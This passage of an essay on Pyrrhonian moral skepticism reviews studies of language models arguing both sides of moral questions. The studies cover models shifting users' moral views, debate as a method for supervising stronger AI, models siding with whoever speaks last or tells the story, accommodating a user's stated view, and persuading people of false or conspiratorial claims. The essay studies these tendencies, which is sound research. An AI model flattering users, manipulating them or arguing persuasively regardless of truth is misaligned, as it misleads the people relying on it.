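The list does show that custom alone is weak evidence. If a man disapproves of earrings only because his neighbors do, the Syrians' different custom shows that he needs a better reason. He already has one for disapproving of banditry, since bandits rob and kill people, and the Cilicians' admiration for bandits doesn't weaken it.

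### Whether moral belief adds to suffering

Sextus thinks that people who believe things are good or bad by nature suffer twice when they are in pain, from the pain itself and from the opinion that something bad by nature is happening to them. They feel chased by the Furies when things go badly, and are overexcited and afraid of losing what they have when things go well. The skeptic still feels hunger and pain, but without the added opinion. Sextus gives the example of surgery, where the patient sometimes bears the operation while a bystander faints because he thinks it horrible.

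The example can also be read the opposite way. The patient may be calm because he believes the operation will do him good, and the bystander may have no opinion about the nature of surgery but be unable to stand blood. Strong attachments don't depend on a theory of value either. A mother who suspends judgment about whether anything is good by nature will still be terrified when her child is ill.

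Sextus is right about some cases. Remorse hurts partly because a person believes he did wrong, and someone who thinks his illness is a punishment suffers more than someone who thinks he was unlucky. But moral belief also comforts people, for instance when they suffer for a cause they think is just. Machuca, in *Does Pyrrhonism Have Practical or Epistemic Value?*, concludes that the effect of such beliefs depends on temperament. Some believers in a kind god live in anguish and some agnostics are content, and losing faith in objective values could relieve one person and depress another. He thinks people can find out whether suspending judgment would calm them only by trying it.

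Psychologists' findings offer Sextus little support. Ornelas and Lozano-Vásquez (2023), in *Morality without Competence?*, cite research suggesting that a closed system of beliefs tends to relieve anxiety. They also describe a 2020 study by Attie-Picker, who gave more than two hundred people short texts that presented morality as objective, as relative or with skepticism. Most participants expressed relativist views, whichever text they read. This suggests that fewer people hold the belief Sextus blames for anxiety than he assumed, though it doesn't show how anxious the participants were.

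At the end of his discussion, Sextus goes further and argues that whatever produces something bad is itself bad, that the belief in natural goods and evils produces distress, and that people should therefore avoid that belief. If he accepted this conclusion, he would hold a belief about what is bad. The argument is fair against dogmatists who accept its premises, but it gives them only a motive to drop the belief, not evidence that it is false.

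### How the skeptic acts

Instead of Carneades' persuasive impressions, the Pyrrhonist follows appearances, which Sextus says guide him in four ways:

- **Nature** makes him able to perceive and think.
- **Feelings** drive him, so that hunger leads him to food and thirst to drink.
- **Laws and customs** lead him to treat piety as good and impiety as bad in everyday life.
- **Skills** that he has learned, such as medicine, tell him what to do in his work.

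A skeptical doctor gets up hungry and eats. He joins in religious sacrifices because he grew up doing so, and he treats a fever as his teachers taught him. If someone asks whether the gods exist or whether health is good by nature, he has no opinion.

Sextus offers the list to answer the charge that a skeptic could not act at all. Marchand (2014), in *Les effets politiques de la suspension du jugement* ("The Political Effects of Suspending Judgment"), argues that the list therefore describes how skeptics manage to act and does not recommend that anyone obey the law.

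David Hume objected in 1748 that Pyrrhonism could have no lasting influence on the mind, because "nature is always too strong for principle" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Sextus can agree about hunger, because his account already lets nature and feeling guide the skeptic. The objection is more serious for moral beliefs. A skeptic who sees a man beating a child will probably think it wrong, and it is hard to believe that he thinks only that it appears wrong. But people do permanently lose some moral convictions, such as the belief that eating pork is a sin, so Hume's objection may hold for doubts about cruelty but not for all moral doubt.

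### The tyrant

In *Against the Ethicists*, Sextus considers an opponent who thinks he can force the skeptic to take a moral position. The opponent imagines a tyrant who orders the skeptic to do something unspeakable and threatens him with torture. If the skeptic refuses, he has chosen to suffer or die, and if he obeys, he has chosen to avoid the torture. Either way he prefers one thing to another, so the opponent concludes that he must believe some things are good and others bad.

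Sextus answers that the skeptic lives by ordinary experience, not by philosophical argument, and would do nothing if he had only argument to go on. The laws and customs he grew up with will perhaps lead him to choose one course and avoid the other. Sextus also says the skeptic will bear the hardship more easily than a dogmatist, because he doesn't add the opinion that it is bad by nature.

This answers the opponent, who had assumed that nobody can choose something without believing it is good by nature. Soldiers hold their position because of their training, and many people could not eat a dog even if persuaded that there was nothing wrong with it. Machuca suggests that a skeptic who witnessed torture or murder might likewise feel revulsion and try to stop it.

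But Sextus doesn't say what the skeptic will do. Suppose the tyrant orders two skeptics to kill a prisoner. One comes from a family that would rather die than kill an innocent man, and the other from a family that taught him always to obey the ruler. The first refuses and the second kills, and both have followed their upbringing. Each can say at most that the other's act appears wrong to him. Many children learn both to obey rulers and never to harm the innocent, and a skeptic raised this way will follow whichever rule his upbringing made stronger.

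A dogmatist may also give in to the tyrant out of fear, whatever his theory. But unlike the skeptic, a dogmatist who believes that killing the prisoner is wrong has a reason to resist even if his upbringing taught him obedience.

### Conformity and competence

Critics often complain that someone who lives by custom will never challenge it. Bett thinks the skeptic is unlikely to go far against his society when that would be difficult or unpopular. Machuca replies that a skeptic may have grown up among people who opposed authority, and Marchand points out that laws and customs conflict with one another, so following custom does not always mean following the same rule. These replies show that a skeptic can be a rebel, but not how he could judge that the rebels who raised him were wrong, or how a skeptic who grew up owning slaves in Athens could judge that he should free them. He might free them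 because he came to feel sorry for them, but if he felt nothing, no argument would settle the matter for him.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum calls Pyrrhonism politically dangerous. She argues that people who regard their sense of justice as mere habit are less likely to stand up for it, and that this kind of indifference helped the Nazis gain power. Machuca replies that she assumes some things really are unjust, which is what the skeptic doubts. He also doubts that people with strong convictions are more reliable, since habits from childhood can be harder to lose than conclusions from reflection. The Nazis had many committed believers, so conviction alone is no protection. But Nussbaum is asking for convictions that people can defend with reasons and correct when those reasons turn out to be bad.

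Aristocles of Messene, an ancient follower of Aristotle, asked what sort of judge, friend or citizen a Pyrrhonist would make, and what crime he would refuse to commit. Ornelas and Lozano-Vásquez separate two charges. The first is that Pyrrhonists will behave badly, a factual claim with little evidence for or against it. The second is that Pyrrhonists lack moral competence even when they behave well, because their good acts don't come from moral beliefs of their own. To illustrate the second, they compare two people during the Covid-19 pandemic. Joachim tests himself every week and keeps his distance from others. Marina takes no precautions but happens not to catch or spread the virus. Neither harms anyone, but only Joachim deserves credit for that.

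The comparison with Marina is a little unfair to the skeptic, who is more like someone who keeps his distance because his parents taught him to. Machuca defends such people by pointing out that a two-year-old loves his mother without first believing she deserves it. He also cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that moral judgments mostly come from quick intuitions and that people find reasons for them afterwards. Ornelas and Lozano-Vásquez reply that quick reactions may explain many single acts but not a whole life, which includes decisions such as whether to join a protest or where to send one's children to school.

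They overstate their case when they conclude that everything a Pyrrhonist does is immoral. A man who returns a lost purse out of habit may deserve less praise than one who has thought about honesty, but he has done nothing wrong. The skeptic can also deliberate up to a point, because Sextus counts thinking among the things nature gives him. He can work out which school suits his daughter, or what a custom requires in a new situation. But he can't conclude that the custom itself is unjust without ceasing to suspend judgment.

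### Leaving the risk to others

Navarro (2026), in *The Ethics of Scepticism*, accuses radical skeptics of free riding, or benefiting from a shared effort without contributing to it. He compares a community's beliefs to a basket of apples that everyone helps to fill. Anyone who puts in an apple risks putting in a rotten one, and others can blame him for it. A Pyrrhonist says only how things appear to him, so nobody can show that he was wrong. Navarro compares the Pyrrhonist's contribution to a shiny plastic apple. He adds that the skeptic makes everyone else look reckless, even when they are right. His argument is meant to justify blaming skeptics, not to refute them, and he does not discuss skepticism about ethics in particular.

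The charge also applies easily to moral questions. Suppose a juror in Antiphon's javelin case says that the thrower appears guilty to him, but that he has no view on whether the thrower is guilty. The other jurors have to decide whether the thrower is guilty, and may wrong either him or the dead boy's father. But the skeptic has to vote too, and his vote counts as much as theirs, so he shares their risk of doing harm, though not their risk of holding a false belief.

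Navarro accepts the defense that skeptics are useful because they test what everyone else believes, but only as long as most people are not skeptics, and he thinks blame helps keep their number down. He does not object to people whose doubts stay within reasonable limits. When the arguments on a moral question really are equally good, a person who says so is giving accurate information, while one who picks a side anyway is contributing a belief he has not checked. The charge of free riding therefore applies to a skeptic who keeps suspending judgment after one side proves better supported.

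### A modern moral Pyrrhonism

In *Moral Skepticisms* (2006), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defends a milder position. He keeps his moral beliefs but suspends judgment about whether any moral belief is justified without qualification. In *Pyrrhic Pyrrhonism*, Cullity illustrates the view using the belief that killing homeless people for fun is wrong.

According to Sinnott-Armstrong, a belief is justified only in comparison with a particular set of rivals, just as a jumbo shrimp is large for a shrimp but not for a crustacean. If the rivals are the moral views people normally consider, we can rule them out, and the belief about killing is justified. If they include moral nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts, we can't rule them all out, because every argument against nihilism assumes that it is false. Sinnott-Armstrong sees no way to decide which set of rivals is relevant,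 so he suspends judgment about whether the belief is simply justified.

Cullity objects that this argument undermines itself. Sinnott-Armstrong says it is *better* not to claim that a moral belief is simply justified. A nihilist could deny that any claim is better or worse to make, and Sinnott-Armstrong can't rule out that view either without assuming it is false. So by his own reasoning, he should suspend judgment about his advice. Sextus avoided this problem by not arguing for his own position, but then, as Cullity says, his criticism of other people's arguments gives nobody a reason to suspend judgment.

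Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that his advice is justified in comparison with the rivals people normally consider. Cullity doubts that this is worth much. Beating a set of rivals counts in a belief's favor only if there is a good reason to consider that set. The claim that Julius Caesar took an even number of breaths on the day he died is easily better than the claims that he took one breath or some impossibly large number, but we still have no reason to believe it.

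Cullity thinks that people who are deciding what to do have such a reason. They can't decide without treating some facts as reasons for acting, so they can leave aside the view that there are no reasons at all. Most of them already accept that they have a reason not to do something if it would harm them. Someone who accepts this but denies that harm to other people is also a reason, like Carneades' "wise" man who pushes another off the plank, has to explain the difference. Cullity thinks the usual explanations fail. His argument would not persuade a complete nihilist, but few people in danger of drowning think there are no reasons to do anything.

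A Pyrrhonist would question whether deciding what to do requires judgments about reasons. Sextus' skeptic eats because he is hungry, and if he refuses the tyrant, he does so because of how he grew up. Cullity would say that this is behavior but not action in the full sense, since an agent acts on the thought that there is more reason to do one thing than another. The skeptic can tell the tyrant what stops him from killing the prisoner, but he has no view on whether it is a good reason.

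## Experiments with language models that argue opposed moral positions

Sextus' skeptic had to find an opposing argument for each dogmatist he wanted to cure. A language model argues whichever side it is told to. A user can tell it to argue that a shipwrecked man may take a weaker man's plank, then change "may" to "may not" and get the opposite argument from the same model.

Researchers have used this ability to measure what ancient writers could only guess at, such as how far an argument shifts people's views and how often a verdict depends on who spoke last. Most of the questions they use have no agreed answer, so the experiments show more about how persuasive the arguments are than about how well reasons support them. The models also become outdated quickly, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer flagship models than the ones tested.

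### How far one-sided arguments move people

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote two sets of instructions for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. One set made it reason from duties, such as the duty not to harm an innocent person, and the other made it reason from outcomes and favor whatever does the most good overall. People then discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two versions and gave their own verdict on each dilemma.

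In ten of the dilemmas a harmful act would do more good than harm, so duty forbids it and outcomes favor it. In the other ten it would do too little good, so both outlooks reject it. The researchers needed both kinds because a person who accepts a harmful act may care about the outcome or may simply not mind the harm. They used a standard method that gives each person two scores:

- **The outcome score** is the share of acts he rejects when the outlooks agree, minus the share he rejects when they conflict.
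- **The duty score** is the share he rejects when the outlooks conflict, divided by one minus his outcome score.

If someone rejects nine of the ten acts that both outlooks condemn and four of the ten on which the outlooks conflict, their outcome score is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and their duty score is 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The averages below use rescaled scores, on which people typically differ from one another by about one point.

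In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with the model before answering, and two weeks after that they judged all 20 alone again. Among people who talked to the duty version, the average duty score rose from −0.23 to 0.60, then fell to 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked to the outcome version, the average outcome score rose from −0.24 to 0.60, then fell to 0.44. Neither group's other score changed significantly. Both versions moved people by a little over 0.8 points, and roughly three quarters of the change remained after two weeks.

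Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalized the arguments. But the participants saw the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may just have remembered their earlier answers. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, provides some evidence against this, because it ended with questions the model had never discussed. Participants rated how willing they were to vote for 11 proposed policies, including free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. The researchers estimate that the higher duty scores lowered willingness to vote for each policy by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. Higher outcome scores had no clear effect on any of them.

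These policies do not all belong to one political side. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think mainly about duties worry about doing wrong by acting, and so prefer to leave the law as it is. The estimate is less secure than the main result because the researchers randomly assigned people to a version of the model but could not assign them a duty score. People with high duty scores may dislike new policies for other reasons.

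So the same model moved people in opposite directions. If a dilemma has a right answer and both versions changed people's minds, at least one version led people away from that answer. The changes were similar in size but measured on different scales, so they don't show that the two cases were equally good. Each participant also heard only one case. Someone who talked to both versions might have ended up back where they started, or might have found one case better.

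People who hold strong opinions and argue back may be harder to persuade. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), de Wynter and Yuan let people debate subjects of their own choosing, from cannabis laws to whether cats are better than dogs. Of those who faced GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model given extra rules for debating, 11 percent said they had changed their position. Yet five professional annotators, who read the transcripts without knowing that some of the speakers were models, rated 51 percent of the models' arguments as particularly good, compared with 31 percent of the people's.

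### Whether the two sides come out equal

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, came closer to Antiphon's practice by having each model argue both sides of the same question. They were studying a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, in which two systems debate and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The method works only if lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which resembles Aristotle's claim that truth is easier to argue. Moral questions have no answer key, so they tested whether a model argues more persuasively for the side it believes.

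Carro and colleagues defined a model's "belief" as an answer it gives consistently. They put 300 questions to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A typical question describes a scientist who realizes that the military will probably use his invention for mass destruction, and asks whether he should keep working on it. They told each model to take a clear position, asked every question five times, and then asked it again in different words. They dropped a question if any of the models changed its answer, which left 145. They admit that this is a fairly weak test of belief, and a recorded message would also give the same answer every time.

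Each debater then wrote three speeches of up to about 200 words, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided which position was right. When the debaters wrote simultaneously, the judge ruled on each question 24 times, with different debaters, sides swapped and speeches in both orders. On average, it chose the same position in 84.5 percent of the rulings on a question. Coin tosses would have produced a figure of about 58 percent, since one position would usually come out slightly ahead by luck. So the two sides were usually far from equally persuasive.

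Having the favored position helped a debater win, but skill also mattered. The strongest debater, o3, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80 percent of their debates, even though both models had argued both sides.

All four models also did better when they argued for the side they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is hard. A simpler explanation is that many of the questions are easy, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or whether a student should look up answers during an exam. The debaters seem to have mostly agreed about such cases, and the judge, another language model, probably agreed with them. A model arguing against its belief would then have to defend bribery, for example, to a judge that already disapproved of it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions on which the debaters disagree and the judge has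 no settled answer.

The researchers gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for and one against the debater's belief, without revealing which was which. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments *against* the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though debaters won more debates when they argued for what they believed.

Carro and colleagues mention that lying takes people more effort and leads to more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far this applies to machines. The explanation may just be that an unpopular case needs more support, as the case made by the thrower's father did in Antiphon. The result also depends on two nonhuman judges, one that ruled on whole debates and another that compared single speeches.

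The debaters adapted to their audience too. Before some debates, the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with the model, such as a vindictive man who favors vigilante justice, and let the model choose its side. The models often chose the judge's presumed side over their own, which they rarely did without the description.

A model that answers a moral question consistently may also change its answer after a debate. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models debate 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, then asked each model the original question again. GPT-5 gave a different answer 54.7 percent of the time, DeepSeek V3.1 44.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 24.9 percent. When the models had to choose an action instead of stating a view, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each changed their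 choice about 40 percent of the time.

The change in a model's answer may not last, because the debate is still in its context when it answers, and a new conversation without that text would start from its old position. But the finding makes it harder to say what a model believes, since it can give one answer consistently before the debate and a different one consistently afterward.

How far an argument moves a model also depends on the distance between the model's own answer and the position argued for. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models about 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale from strongly preferring one option to strongly preferring the other. They then showed each model an argument for a position on the other side of the scale. If that position was one or two points from the model's own answer, the model typically moved 30 to 50 percent of the way toward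 it. If it was four or more points away, the model moved only 7 to 24 percent of the way.

The arguments for more distant positions might have been worse, so Wang and Koch had another model rate how persuasive each argument was. Controlling for these ratings made little difference to the result. Among arguments rated equally persuasive, those for positions further from a model's own moved it less. Carneades would have faced the same difficulty with any audience he wanted to move to a middle position. The pattern did not hold for a small set of factual questions, on which one model, Qwen-3.7-Max, did not move toward the false answer at all.

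### Verdicts that depend on who speaks last

Cicero let the defender of justice speak last, which would have helped that side with some model judges. When the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment took turns responding to each other, the judge favored whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings. The second speaker had a real advantage, since the other debater could not answer the final speech. Other researchers have changed the order without giving either side an extra reply.

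Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas, half of them everyday problems and half choices that an AI system might face. Each dilemma came with one reason for an action and one against it. A scripted user described the situation, gave both reasons and asked what to do. The reasons came in either one message or two, and their order varied. The models were GPT-5.4 pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

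The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro score the final advice on a scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). In a sample, its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86 percent of the time, while the human raters matched each other 94 percent of the time.

Reversing the order of the two reasons flipped the recommendation for or against the action in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in two separate messages instead of one flipped it in 10 to 24 percent. Order had a clear effect only when the reasons came in separate messages, and the later reason then usually had more influence.

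Part of this may be a sensible reading of the user. Someone who hears half the story, gets advice and then says "but it would hurt my brother" seems to be raising an objection that matters to him. Tennant and colleagues allow that order could hint at this. But the reasons were the same in both orders, and a user who adds one as an afterthought would not expect it to reverse the advice.

Another possible excuse is that the researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. If the reasons are nearly equal, a very small influence will move the verdict from one side to the other. But the scale allowed "it depends", so a model that found the reasons equal could have given that answer in both orders. Instead, some users would have been advised to act and others not to, on the same facts.

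When the user began by saying what he thought he should do, the GPT model and both Gemini models shifted toward his view by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, and by as much as 1.5 points in individual cases. Their reasons changed as well as their verdicts. Tennant and colleagues used a model to check the replies and found more language that helped the user go ahead with a clear conscience. Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly.

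A model's steadiness is good only if it still responds to relevant reasons. None of the models changed its advice when the user talked about the weather, but they did when he added a relevant fact. For example, if a model had advised him to expose a resort's unethical practices, he might reply that he had no internet connection and was leaving in two hours. Such facts shifted the verdict by up to 0.66 points in the everyday dilemmas. But in the dilemmas about AI systems, a new reason *for* acting shifted Claude's verdict by only 0.15 points, so its resistance to the user's opinion may be partly a general tendency to keep its verdict.

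### Models as judges of advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested the same weakness with longer arguments, using 15 court appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so competent experts disagreed about the right answer. Four models wrote arguments for both parties: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty model judges then decided the cases. They were drawn from a range of models, most of them tested at two reasoning settings, and included every advocate except GPT-4o.

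Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen party, so the merits of the cases should have evened out. With a judge who considered only the merits, every advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability by how far the results depart from an even split. If one advocate beats another in 75 trials out of 100, for example, the judge's persuadability is (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25.

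All 20 judges were persuadable to some degree. On average, the stronger advocate won about 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairing, it won 63 to 91 percent of the time. Some advantage is acceptable, because a good lawyer may notice a point that the judge would have missed. But hiring a different advocate should not raise a party's chances from even to nine in ten when the facts and the law are the same.

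The advocates' arguments had some effect on the outcome. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against themselves, giving one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The case itself also affected the outcome, since most of the judges significantly favored one party in more than half of the 15 cases, whichever advocate represented it.

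The researchers then reversed the order of the parties in trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. In a separate test, they had each judge decide a case without arguments, then gave it a single argument for the opposite result.

| Judge | Reversing the order changed the result | A single opposing argument changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, longer reasoning | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 17% |
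| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano did no better as a judge than a coin toss, which would change the result half the time. Yet in the main experiment it was one of the least persuadable judges, because neither advocate could gain much of an advantage with it. It usually gave in when it heard only one side, so someone who looked only at the main experiment's measure might have wrongly thought it judged independently. Suttle and Lillis conclude that it probably could not tell the stronger argument from the weaker. Two opposed arguments can therefore balance either because they are equally good or because the listener can't judge them.

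The larger models held out much better against a single argument, but this depended on how the argument was presented. When the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 its own earlier decision and then had a user argue against it, the model changed its decision 55 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent when it saw only the argument. A second party in the case removes some of this pressure, because a judge can't side with both.

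Carro and colleagues required their judges to pick a position, and Suttle and Lillis required theirs to name the winning party, so neither study's judges could declare a tie. De Wynter and Yuan allowed draws when they asked four models to score their 51 debates. Human annotators called 24 percent of the debates draws, while no model called more than 4 percent draws. The annotators often disagreed with each other about who had won, so their verdicts are not a definitive standard. Even so, a model that almost always names a winner is poorly suited to measuring how often two cases are equally strong.

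### Rewarding a model for good arguments

Practice at arguing might improve a model that judges badly. Aristotle expected something similar of his students. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this in *Consistency Is Not Validity* with Gemma-4 4B, a small model much weaker than Google's leading ones.

One experiment used 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, with a logic program to check that the character in each could fulfill either of two duties but not both. A language model argued every dilemma from five ethical outlooks, including duty, outcomes and care for others. It wrote eight arguments for each dilemma and outlook. The same model then judged every pair of these arguments in both orders, and was rewarded for the ones that won.

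Before training the model, the researchers tested it as a judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and rated. When it preferred the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were presented, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5 percent of the time. It gave no consistent preference in about a third of the pairs.

They then tested the model on moral questions it had not seen in training.

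| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model steadier and more direct but did not improve its judgment. The most worrying result is in the third row. In nearly half the conflicts, the model agreed with whichever person told the story, and training left this almost unchanged. In the javelin case, such a model would tell the thrower's father that his son was innocent and the dead boy's father that the thrower was guilty. The model also did slightly worse after training on fables, the one test with an accepted answer.

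The model's style did change. It used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less often. This style received higher rewards under all five outlooks, so the model learned to sound decisive whichever one it was defending.

The eight competing arguments in the training all came from the same outlook, so the model never had to compare the best case from duty with the best case from outcomes. Aristotle, by contrast, told his students to look for flaws in each argument on both sides. Rewarding the model for finding such flaws might work better, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not test this.

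They tested a simpler method, showing the untrained model four examples of good answers before each question. This reduced changes of verdict to 2.1 percent and siding with the storyteller to 26.8 percent, so the second fault can be at least partly corrected. But the model then accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases, far more than before.

The experiment used one small model, and larger models might respond differently. The researchers ran each version of the training only once, but two variations, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, likewise made its verdicts steadier without improving its judgment. This finding rules out using steadiness alone as a sign of good moral judgment.

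### When balance comes from instructions

A model may present both sides of a moral question because its developer told it to. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to give balanced information on questions where reasonable people disagree because of their values, such as the ethics of abortion. Anthropic wants the models not to volunteer their own opinions on such questions by default. It also wants them to be able to make the strongest case for views they don't hold, but not to pretend that a question is open when the evidence is clear. OpenAI gave similar guidance in the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, telling its models to describe the significant views fairly and give each attention in proportion to its support.

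Researchers who want a verdict have to counteract this kind of guidance. When Carro and colleagues measured their models' beliefs, they told the models not to take a neutral stance, and they told the debaters that they could not concede. With other instructions, the same models might have given a careful survey of both sides. An even-handed answer about abortion can therefore result from a company's policy rather than from the model comparing the arguments and finding them equal.

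## Whether balanced machine arguments are a reason to suspend moral judgment

When Sextus had no answer to an argument, he could only say that one might exist, and Button thinks that possibility is not enough to balance the argument. A person with a language model can get an actual counterargument. If she believes that a shipwrecked man may not push a weaker man off a plank, she can ask for the best argument that he may, and read it a few seconds later.

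A Pyrrhonist could use this to argue for suspending judgment about morality in general:

1. For any moral claim, a language model can write a case against it that seems as good as the case for it.
2. Someone who has two opposed arguments that seem equally good, and nothing else to go on, has no reason to prefer either conclusion.
3. So nobody has a reason to prefer any moral claim to its rival.

The first statement is too strong. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the judge usually favored the same position whichever model defended it. The statement may still hold for many disputed questions, since models can argue systematically from duties or from outcomes, as Lyu and colleagues point out. The bigger problem is that the third statement drops the second's condition "and nothing else to go on". Most people have some reason for their moral beliefs besides the essay they have just read.

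An opponent of suspending judgment can draw a different conclusion from the same ability. If a model, like a lawyer for hire, can argue persuasively for whichever side a reader picks, she can't judge whether its conclusion is true by how persuasive its case is. A persuasive case against her belief is therefore no reason to give up that belief.

### Machines that persuade without regard to truth

Clark and Bringsjord (2024), in *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents*, define sophistry as trying to persuade people with an argument that the speaker knows is, or may well be, invalid or based on a false premise. One of their examples goes roughly like this:

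1. If milder punishments deter crime, the state should not execute anyone.
2. Milder punishments do not deter crime.
3. So the state should execute some criminals.

Both premises could be true and the conclusion false, for instance if executions don't deter crime either.

In 2010 Clark described a program called the lying machine, which builds arguments of this kind. It keeps its own beliefs separate from its model of the audience's beliefs, and uses a psychological theory to predict which mistakes people will make. Some of its arguments exploit a puzzle about a hand of cards. Exactly one of two statements is true: "If there is a king, there is an ace" or "If there isn't a king, there is an ace." Nearly everyone concludes that there is an ace. In fact there is no ace, because one of the statements is false, and in standard logic an if-statement is false only when its first part is true and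 its second part is false.

Clark gave people reasoning problems with two competing arguments, one for each answer. On half the problems, a machine had written a fallacious argument and a person had written a valid one. Readers still tended to prefer the machine's arguments. Their accuracy was 55 percentage points lower on these problems than on those where the machine's argument was valid, and they were confident on both. The result shows that readers can miss a fallacy even when they have the correct reasoning in front of them. It doesn't show how often they do, because Clark chose problems that people tend to get wrong.

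Clark and Bringsjord don't count language models as sophists. They think a sophist needs beliefs and intentions, and a language model has neither because it processes only numbers. Processing only numbers is a weak reason to rule these out, since the lying machine also runs on a computer that stores everything as numbers. Whether a language model counts as a sophist also matters little to the reader, who is no better off if a fallacy was unintentional.

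In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates complains that an orator can convince ignorant people that he knows more than the experts without knowing the truth himself. He compares the orator to a cook who pretends to know what food is best for the body. Some critics make the same complaint about GPT-4. They say it produces convincing text by imitating what people have written, and has no reasons of its own for its conclusions.

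The comparison fits a model that argues for whatever conclusion the user assigns, but its arguments for true and false conclusions can still differ in accuracy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, two older OpenAI models, which defended an assigned answer. The models made false statements in 94 percent of conversations when the answer was wrong, compared with 7 percent when it was right. Someone who could check every statement would have caught most of the wrong answers, but the participants mostly did not. The model persuaded 81 percent of those who initially disagreed with it when it was right, and 71 percent when it was wrong.

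Instructions can widen that difference. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An automated check rated 91 percent of the theories false. GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it raised belief by 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11. How much a reader can learn from being persuaded therefore depends partly on the model's instructions.

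### A reader who cannot check the premises

Suppose a reader can't check an argument and notices only that it persuades her. She can work out how much this should change her confidence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Confidence of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1.

New odds = old odds × (chance that the argument persuades her if its conclusion is true ÷ chance that it persuades her if its conclusion is false)

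If the argument is equally likely to persuade her whether its conclusion is true or false, the fraction is 1 and her odds don't change. The same is true of a persuasive argument for the other side. So if she started at 0.8, the Pyrrhonist's balanced pair leaves her at 0.8 rather than 0.5.

But she should lower her confidence if she got to 0.8 by trusting such an argument. Suppose she was at 0.5, read one machine argument, and moved to 0.8 because she assumed that arguments like it are four times as likely to persuade her when their conclusions are true than when they are false. If she now learns that they persuade her equally often whether or not their conclusions are true, she should go back to 0.5.

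She has lost the support for her belief but has not received evidence against it. In the same way, a juror who learns that a witness would have accused Leon whether or not he was guilty should ignore the testimony. It doesn't follow that Leon is innocent, and the juror may still convict him if the stolen goods were under his bed. Evidence against a belief is more likely to turn up if the belief is false than if it is true, such as a reliable witness's report of seeing Leon in another town.

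| Where the reader starts | What happens | Where she should end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, for reasons unrelated to the machine | She learns that its arguments persuade equally well whether true or false | 0.8 |
| 0.8, reached from 0.5 by trusting one machine argument at 4 to 1 | She learns the same thing | 0.5 |
| 0.8, for reasons unrelated to the machine | She meets an opposing argument of a kind that really does favor truth 4 to 1 | 0.5 |
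| 0.5 | An argument persuades her, and persuasion favors truth 60 to 40 | 0.6 |

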